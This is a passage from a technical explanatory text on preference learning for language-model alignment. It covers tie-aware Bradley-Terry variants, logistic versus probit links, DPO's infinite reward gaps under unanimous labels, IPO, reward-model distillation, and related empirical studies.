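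A tie is the easiest way to label a slight preference, but developers often discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, cite the Llama 3 developers, who removed pairs of similar responses before DPO, and the Qwen2 developers, who kept only the best and worst of several responses. After such filtering, little in the data prevents a network from assigning large reward gaps to pairs of similar quality.

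Two older extensions of BTL allow ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, a response wins only if the noisy difference in its favour exceeds a threshold α, so it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(α − d)), where d is its reward minus the other response's. Davidson's model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Unlike the Rao-Kupper model, it preserves the BTL odds among people who express a preference. Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good responses tie half the time. Training on a recorded tie then moves the reward gap towards zero. At a gap of 2, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.67 in the Rao-Kupper model and 0.23 in Davidson's.

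They tested both on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and took the two with the closest automatic quality scores as a tie. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better version marked as the winner, made the results worse. Neither of the models that allow ties had this problem. No person judged whether the translations were tied, so the experiment shows that the losses can handle ties, but it doesn't show how reliably annotators report them.

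The same model works when several people judge the same pair. If k of n annotators choose a response, the developer can put p = k/n into the average loss above. Five answers separate slight preferences from near-certain ones quite well. All five favour the better response 8% of the time when the preference probability is 0.6, and 95% of the time when it is 0.99. But five answers can't separate 0.99 from 0.999, because at 0.999 all five favour the better response 99.5% of the time. Collecting five answers per pair also means the same budget covers only a fifth as many pairs. And if the same people judge many pairs, as the secretaries did, their answers may be correlated. Agresti notes that the estimates are still sound in large samples, but the usual standard errors are not.

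A sensible compromise is to collect repeated labels for a random sample of pairs and keep those pairs out of training. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and not reading its scores as absolute values. Repeated labels make calibration easy to check. Among pairs with a predicted preference probability of about 0.9, annotators should choose the favoured response about nine times in ten.

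### When only the order matters

This effort may seem unnecessary if a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Sun and colleagues make this argument for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Any increasing transformation of the scores would leave that choice unchanged. They therefore propose a simpler reward model, an ordinary classifier that predicts from one response alone whether it won its comparison, and they use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

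They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six base models and two main datasets, choosing the best of 500 responses. Existing reward models simulated the annotators' labels, with errors that followed a logistic rule. The classifiers generally did better, but the BTL models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. So even the correct link function did not guarantee the better reward model. The experiments did not include a normal link, so they do not directly measure how much the choice between links matters.

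The argument also assumes that the fitted scores are in the right order, but their order can depend on the link. Suppose annotators prefer A to M with probability 0.9, M to R with probability 0.9, and B to R with probability 0.99, and nobody compares A with B. BTL gives odds over R of 81 for A and 99 for B, while Case V places A 2.56 units above R and B only 2.33. Both models fit the three known probabilities exactly, but a best-of-N system choosing between A and B would pick B under BTL and A under Case V.

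Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, gives another reason to care about the link. Developers often train the policy to earn high rewards, with a KL penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then normalizes. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change this policy, and neither does multiplying all rewards by a positive constant if the developer adjusts β to keep the same distance from the reference policy. Other increasing transformations change it. The reward gap implied by a preference probability of 0.999 is 17 times the gap implied by 0.6 under the logistic link, but 12 times under the probit link, so no value of β can make the two policies the same.

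Kallus tested this in a simulation with ten possible responses per prompt and 1,000 comparisons, repeated 1,000 times. DPO, which assumes a logistic link, did well when the true link was logistic and worse as it moved away from that. A method that estimates the link along with the policy did best throughout. But the most extreme link in the simulation is nearly flat around zero, with a preference probability of 0.52 at a gap of 0.75, 0.75 at 1.5, and 0.98 at 2.25. It differs from the logistic far more than the normal does, so the harm to performance from confusing the normal and logistic links is probably much smaller.

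The argument that only the order of rewards matters therefore holds for best-of-N sampling if the order is correct, but it doesn't apply to a policy trained with a KL penalty, where large reward gaps have the most influence.

### Evidence from fitting several links

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to fit both the logistic and the normal link to the same human comparisons of AI responses and report which predicts held-out answers better. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the effect of a failed Bradley-Terry assumption on DPO as a less studied question. Researchers often choose the link for convenience. Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, use the normal link in a system that helps a person find a suitable language model through a few comparisons. They describe uncertainty about the person's preferences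 with normal distributions, and averaging a normal link over that uncertainty gives another normal curve, while averaging a logistic link gives no such simple formula.

The closest recent comparison uses sports results. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, starts with the logistic link and replaces it with the increasing curve that best fits the results, sometimes refitting the players' scale values as well. He tested the predictions on held-out pairs from a season each of English football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis. For football and baseball, the learned curve reduced prediction error when there was little training data. Yamasaki attributes similar gains in his simulations to overfitting by the ordinary model rather than to a wrong link. For tennis, with 457 players, the learned curve helped over a wider range of training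 sizes, and he thinks the logistic link may be wrong there.

A learned curve can also reach exactly zero or one. If it assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurs in the held-out data, the logarithmic loss is infinite, so Yamasaki's main tests use squared error. A developer who learned a reward model's link this way would need to keep the curve away from zero and one, for example with a lapse rate.

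Agresti fit both links to the same human answers but didn't hold any out. The fit statistics for the typewriter ribbons were 49.8 for the logistic model and 54.8 for the normal, each with 53 degrees of freedom. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the answers were about 12 times as probable under the fitted logistic model. This is modest evidence for the logistic model, and correlation between each secretary's answers weakens it.

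Developers could run a better test on data they already have by training two reward models that differ only in their link, with matched scales, and comparing their predictions on held-out pairs. With the conversion rate of 1.702, for example, a difference of two Case V units gives a preference probability of 0.968 under the logistic link and 0.977 under the normal, and about 2,500 answers would be enough to distinguish the two. But if annotators answer at random on 2% of pairs, a true probability of 0.977 also produces a recorded frequency of 0.968, so developers would have to estimate the lapse rate first.

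## Training a policy on certain preferences

Developers use reward gaps to train a policy. A KL penalty normally limits how far a finite gap can move the policy from where it started, but no penalty can do this for the infinite gaps that unanimous comparisons tend to produce.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces response y, and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference policy, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. The developer wants to maximise

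Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where both sums run over all responses. The first is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the standard solution. Dividing by β and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

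−Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β))].

The weights π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, but dividing them by their sum Z gives a policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective now equals ln Z minus the KL divergence of π from π*. The developer can't change ln Z, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy. For two responses w and l, Z cancels from the odds:

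π*(w)/π*(l) = [π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)] × e^((r(w) − r(l))/β).

If the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, a reward gap of 2 makes w 7.4 times as likely as l when β = 1, and 1.2 times as likely when β = 10.

### Training without a reward model

The traditional method fits a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to bring the policy close to π*. DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither step. It uses the formula for π* in reverse, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains. Solving for the reward gives

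r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of the reward gap. Any policy therefore implies a reward gap between a chosen response w and a rejected response l:

d = β × { ln[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − ln[π(l)/π_ref(l)] }.

DPO adjusts the policy to reduce the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−d)), using this d. For example, with β = 0.1, doubling the probability of w and halving that of l gives d = 0.14, or a preference probability of 0.53.

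If the policy has a separate parameter for each response, DPO fits BTL by maximum likelihood, with β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the scale value of y. Ford's condition for finite estimates therefore applies. Azar and colleagues prove that whenever finite rewards minimise the BTL loss, DPO and the two-stage method have the same best policy, even if the preferences don't fit BTL.

### When one response always wins

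If w is preferred to l with probability one, the fitted reward gap in BTL is infinite. Dividing the gap by β leaves it infinite, so the best policy never produces l. Azar and colleagues make this argument, as do Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*.

The penalty fails because it stays finite even when the policy drops a response entirely, while the reward gap between w and l is infinite. If the reference policy produces w and l half the time each, switching entirely to w incurs a penalty of β ln 2. When β = 100, that is about 69 units of reward, which is large but still finite.

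The table shows the probability that the best policy gives to l in this case.

| Preference probability of w over l | Reward gap | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | 0.445 | 0.495 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 | 0.387 | 0.489 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.001 | 0.334 | 0.483 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 100, raising the preference probability from 0.9 to 0.999 hardly affects the policy, but certainty eliminates l. With β = 10, a finite gap would reduce l's probability to 1% only if the preference probability were within about 10⁻²⁰ of one. No experiment could distinguish such a preference from a certain one, or even from one of 0.999999, yet the three preferences lead to very different policies. With β = 0.1, the difference between certainty and near certainty matters little in practice, because even a preference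 probability of 0.9 almost eliminates l.

The normal link has the same problem. When its slope at zero matches the logistic's, it gives l a probability of 0.379 instead of 0.334 in the third row at β = 10, but the last row is still zero. A link based on bounded noise would reach one at a finite gap, so training on a unanimous comparison would stop pushing the responses apart once they reached that gap. However, a single label against a response that far ahead would have zero probability and an infinite loss.

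DPO's minimum can exclude a response even when the true preference against it is less than 1. Azar and colleagues consider a true preference of 0.8 that looks like 1 in a small sample. Three labels all favour the better response 51% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. When all the labels favour the better response, DPO's minimum excludes the other, which one annotator in five would have chosen.

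### How far training gets

The loss is lowest at an infinite gap, but training stops long before reaching it. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that after 3,000 steps of DPO training, the margin between chosen and rejected responses was 465 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, 257 on GSM8K and 15 on AIME. On the programming benchmark MBPP, it was 160 after 1,000 steps. With 10% label noise, the margins were 44, 41, 8.8 and 46, respectively. BTL predicts smaller gaps when labels are noisy, since the wrong labels supply the exceptions that keep an estimate finite.

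The stopping point also changes the effect of β. Kruzhilov supposes that training on a pair effectively ends when the gradient falls below some tolerance t. Since β multiplies the gradient, the gap in log-probability ratios, d/β, then ends at

(1/β) ln(β/t − 1).

If β is below 2t, the policy never moves. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6t and shrinks as β increases further. In experiments with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but the policy barely moved at the smallest β tested. Reducing the penalty can therefore keep the policy closer to the reference, the opposite of what the formula for π* predicts.

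The loss doesn't show how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so developers should measure the KL divergence directly. Two of Kruzhilov's runs had almost the same loss on held-out pairs, but one had about three times the KL divergence of the other, and their win rates on a standard test differed by about 14 percentage points.

### Chosen responses can become rare too

The DPO loss depends on the ratio of two probabilities, so a policy can reduce it by making both responses rare, provided that the rejected one becomes rarer still. Suppose the reference policy gives probability 0.3 to the chosen response, 0.3 to the rejected one and 0.4 to a third response that nobody has judged. With β = 1, two possible results of training are:

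| | Chosen | Rejected | Third response | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.599 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0017 | 0.41 |
| Second policy | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.91 |

The developer wanted the first policy. The second almost always gives the unjudged response, yet it has the lower loss. An explicit KL penalty would count the second policy's larger divergence against it, but the DPO loss has no such term.

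Fisch and colleagues prove a general version of this result for datasets in which no response appears twice and each has its own parameter. A policy minimises the DPO loss if the probability of every rejected response goes to zero while every chosen response keeps some positive probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to any other response, including ones outside the dataset. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a policy but doesn't remove these minima. The assumptions are less artificial than they look, since preference data usually contain one or a few labels per pair and the policy may have billions of parameters.

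They also analyse a toy policy that picks each word independently. Suppose annotators choose "a good short answer" over "a bad short answer". Only one word differs, so training makes "good" more likely and "bad" less likely. As training continues, "good" becomes so much more likely than the other words that the most probable output is "good good good good", and the chosen sentence becomes rare. Real language models take context into account, so they need not fail this way, but the example shows why pairs of nearly identical responses are risky: almost all of the training signal falls on the few words that differ.

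### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues trace the infinite gap to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself, so a response's reward is its average probability of winning against a response drawn from the policy that produced the data. IPO keeps the same KL penalty.

Suppose this policy produces w and l equally often, and w always beats l. Against a response drawn at random from the policy, w wins with probability 3/4, because half the time the other response is also w and each is equally likely to win. By the same reasoning, l wins with probability 1/4. The reward gap is therefore 1/2 instead of infinity, and with a uniform reference policy, l still has a probability of 0.007 when β = 0.1, 0.38 when β = 1, and 0.49 when β = 10.

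To train on single labels, IPO uses a squared error. Let g be the difference in log-probability ratios, so that g = d/β. Each label enters once as a win for w, with a target of 1/β, and once as a loss for l, with a target of zero:

½[(g − 1/β)² + g²].

Apart from a constant, the loss is (g − 1/(2β))², which is smallest when the gap g equals its target, 1/(2β), and rises again if the gap exceeds it.

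IPO treats all strong preferences almost alike. If p is the probability that one response is preferred to another, IPO's reward gap between them is p − 1/2, which is 0.49 when p is 0.99 and 0.499 when p is 0.999. At β = 1, IPO's best policy gives the less preferred response a probability of 0.380 or 0.378 respectively, whereas DPO's best policy gives it 0.01 or 0.001. Whether this is a drawback depends on the application. A developer who wants a harmful response to be a thousand times rarer than a harmless one may need to make β very small, which also magnifies every slight preference.

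Azar and colleagues compared the methods on small artificial problems. In the first, three labels ranked three possible responses a, b, c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose a, however strong the penalty, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. The theory predicts this, since no label favours another response over a.

The paper's other two experiments are less convincing. One is supposed to show that DPO eliminates a response that has never won, but the printed dataset has one label for a over b and one for b over a, so the DPO loss doesn't depend on the third response. The claim is correct for a response that has lost at least once and never won.

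The last experiment has four responses with these preference probabilities, where each row gives the probability of beating the response in each column:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.01 | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | – |

With β = 0.1, IPO picked the fourth response, which beats all the others. DPO picked the first, and Azar and colleagues attribute this to that response's near-certain win over the second. But if annotators compare all pairs equally often, BTL ranks responses by their total expected wins, which are 2.25 for the fourth and 1.49 for the first. The exact minimum of the DPO loss would therefore favour the fourth response as well. DPO's choice of the first must come from sampling, unfinished training, or comparing some pairs more often than others.

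*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* supports the main prediction about IPO on language models. IPO's final margins were 0.4 on MATH, 8.5 on GSM8K, −0.3 on AIME and 1.1 on MBPP, and label noise barely changed them. A small margin isn't evidence of a better policy, though, and the slightly negative margin on AIME means IPO learned nothing useful there.

With a fixed target, a new label can also weaken the preference it supports. Suppose annotators prefer a to b and b to c. IPO can fit both labels exactly, which makes the gap between a and c twice the target. If an annotator then prefers a to c, minimizing the squared error shrinks that gap to 4/3 of the target. Fisch and colleagues point out that the new label should have increased confidence that a is better than c.

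With one label per pair, IPO also aims at the same gap for every preference, slight or strong. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that this exaggerates weak preferences and dampens strong ones, and proposes using a reward model to set the strength of training for each pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead asks people which of two preferences is stronger. One way of choosing these questions made the policy better at telling good responses from bad but worse at writing good ones. Choosing the questions at random produced better responses than DPO with fixed margins or margins based on ratings.

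Adaptive margins also address a weakness of DPO unrelated to infinite gaps. In *AMaPO* (2025), a Mistral model trained with DPO correctly ranked 89.8% of easy pairs, where style was a helpful clue, but only 18.7% of hard pairs. Widening the gaps on pairs the model already ranks correctly does not help it rank the others.

### Keeping the reward model

The older two-stage method often avoids DPO's problem because, as Azar and colleagues explain, its reward model underfits in practice. A perfect fit would require infinite rewards, but developers regularise the model or stop training early, so the gaps between its rewards stay finite even when every comparison is unanimous. For example, if the gap between w and l stops at 5, a policy trained with β = 10 and a uniform reference still gives l a probability of 0.378. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

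Fisch and colleagues restore it by distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the output of another. They first fit a reward model to the labels, then train the policy so that its implied reward gap d matches the reward model's gap for each pair:

[r(w) − r(l) − d]².

The target is finite, so the policy keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy could produce. If the training pairs cover all possible responses, this loss provably has the same best policy as reinforcement learning with the same rewards. The developer can compute the rewards once in advance, so training remains nearly as simple as DPO. The pairs don't need labels at this stage, because the reward model supplies the targets.

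A reward model can also be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues tried using several. In their "pessimistic" version, the policy is trained to maximize its improvement over the reference policy, as scored by whichever reward model gives that improvement the lowest score. This is equivalent to finding the best policy for each reward model and choosing the one closest to the reference policy.

They tested the methods on summaries of online posts. The judge, a reward model trained on human labels, scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. When it won half the time or less, every method with distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and an ensemble of five reward models, trained on data with different length biases, generally did best. When it won more than 60% of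 the time, distilling from a single reward model worked best. DPO with pessimism but no distillation did not beat the distilled versions, so finite targets seem to have mattered more than pessimism.

On a dialogue dataset without an artificial bias, the gains were much smaller. A language model judge rated the ensemble's responses better than DPO's in 49.7% of cases and worse in 46.9%, with the rest tied. The case for distillation is therefore strongest when the labels are unrepresentative. The summary experiments may also favour distillation, because their judge was a reward model and a distilled policy learns from a similar model. Finite rewards can still be inaccurate, because the size of the gaps between them depends on how the reward model was regularised.

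### Unstable predictions for unseen pairs

Near-certain preferences cause a different problem when a model uses them to predict comparisons missing from the data. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies three responses i, j and k, where the data compare i with k and k with j, but not i with j. The triples function gives the missing probability p(i,j) as F(x + y), where x = F⁻¹(p(i,k)) and y = F⁻¹(p(k,j)).

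If p(i,k) = F(x) and p(k,j) = F(y), where F is the link function and f is its slope, a small change in p(i,k) changes p(i,j) by f(x + y)/f(x) times as much. When p(i,k) is close to one, x is large and f(x) is close to zero. If p(k,j) is close enough to zero that y cancels most of x, f(x + y) is not small, so the ratio can be arbitrarily large. The proof works for any smooth, symmetric link function that increases everywhere and reaches one only at infinity, including those of Case V and BTL.

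This happens when i and j both beat k almost every time. For example, if two grandmasters are ranked by their results against a beginner, one unexpected loss could reverse their order.

In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, p(k,j) is 0.02 and the data put p(i,k) at 0.99. Two training runs on the same data miss this value slightly in opposite directions:

| Learned p(i,k) | Odds of i over k | p(i,j), BTL | p(i,j), Case V |
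|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.995 | 0.952 |
| 0.9801 | 49.3 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

The odds of k over j are 1 to 49, so BTL gives odds of 9,999/49 = 204 for i over j in the first run and 49.3/49 = 1.005 in the second. For the first run, the paper prints the probability of i over j as 0.96, and as 0.95 in a later passage, but its formula gives 0.995. The correction strengthens the argument, because the two runs differ by more than the paper reports. Case V is somewhat less sensitive. At p(i,k) = 0.99, a small change in p(i,k) changes p(i,j) by 22 times as much in BTL and 14 times as much in Case V.

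However, the difference between 0.9999 and 0.9801 is small only on the probability scale. In BTL, the log-odds of i over k differ by 5.3 between the runs, and the log-odds of i over j differ by the same amount, so the model doesn't magnify the difference on that scale. But ordinary amounts of data can't determine such extreme log-odds. A hundred comparisons would probably all favor i over k at 0.9999, and would still all do so 13% of the time at 0.9801. About ten labels comparing i with j directly would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

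Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same instability in a trained policy. They wrote artificial datasets of comparisons among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, and the first and third were never compared. The second animal's win rate against the third varied across datasets from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO, using three random seeds and all six orders of the animals, then prompted each trained model 200 times to state a preference.

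The learned preference between the first and third animals swung from near zero to near one after fairly small changes in the data, but some of the large shifts occurred outside the regions where the theory predicts high sensitivity. BTL predicts that nearly all the change comes at the very start. If the second animal beats the third in 5% of comparisons, the first should already beat the third with probability 0.84. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the discrepancy comes from existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimisation. When they lowered the preference for the first animal over the second from 99% to 50%, the learned preferences changed more gradually, as BTL predicts. They also found the main result in a second model, Zephyr-7B. The experiment is good evidence that near-certain training preferences make a policy erratic, but weaker evidence that the triples function is the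 reason.

They also examined two existing reward models on 8,552 pairs of responses from a public dataset. A 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia gave the chosen response a probability of at least 0.99 in 21% of pairs, while a much smaller model from OpenAssistant did so in only 2%. Since the pairs were the same, these near-certain preferences reflect the reward models more than the annotators. The counts also allow a rough check of calibration. When the Nvidia model gave one response a probability of about 0.9 or more, the annotators had chosen the other response 31% of the time. For the OpenAssistant model, the figure was 5.5%. At least on this dataset, many of the Nvidia model's near-certain preferences were overconfident.

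In one case, they added a sentence to a refusal to help with a poisoning. The Nvidia model's preference for the refusal over a long harmful response fell only from 0.9993 to 0.9820, but its preference for the refusal over a shorter harmful response fell from 0.95 to 0.44. Both changes come from the same drop of about 3.3 units in the refusal's score. A developer who looked only at the first comparison would have missed this drop, so monitoring the scores or log-odds is safer than monitoring the probabilities.

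### Rewards that the policy can't represent

DPO can also go wrong for reasons other than near-certain preferences. Its derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this limitation can make DPO fail even with unlimited data that fit BTL exactly.

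In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and produces the three responses in the proportions e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. It starts at θ = 0, with all three equally likely and an average reward of 2. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Annotators prefer A to C with probability 0.73, and DPO matches this by setting βθ = 1. With β = 10, θ becomes 0.1. The policy now produces A most often and B, the best response, least often, and its average reward falls to 1.97.

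Reinforcement learning with the true rewards and the same penalty would move θ to about −0.05 and raise the average reward to 2.02. DPO would also move θ in the right direction if annotators compared all three pairs equally often. With DPO, then, the choice of which pairs to label can determine which response the policy favours, even when every label is correct. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss so that the policy no longer has to account for every reward gap by itself. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did.
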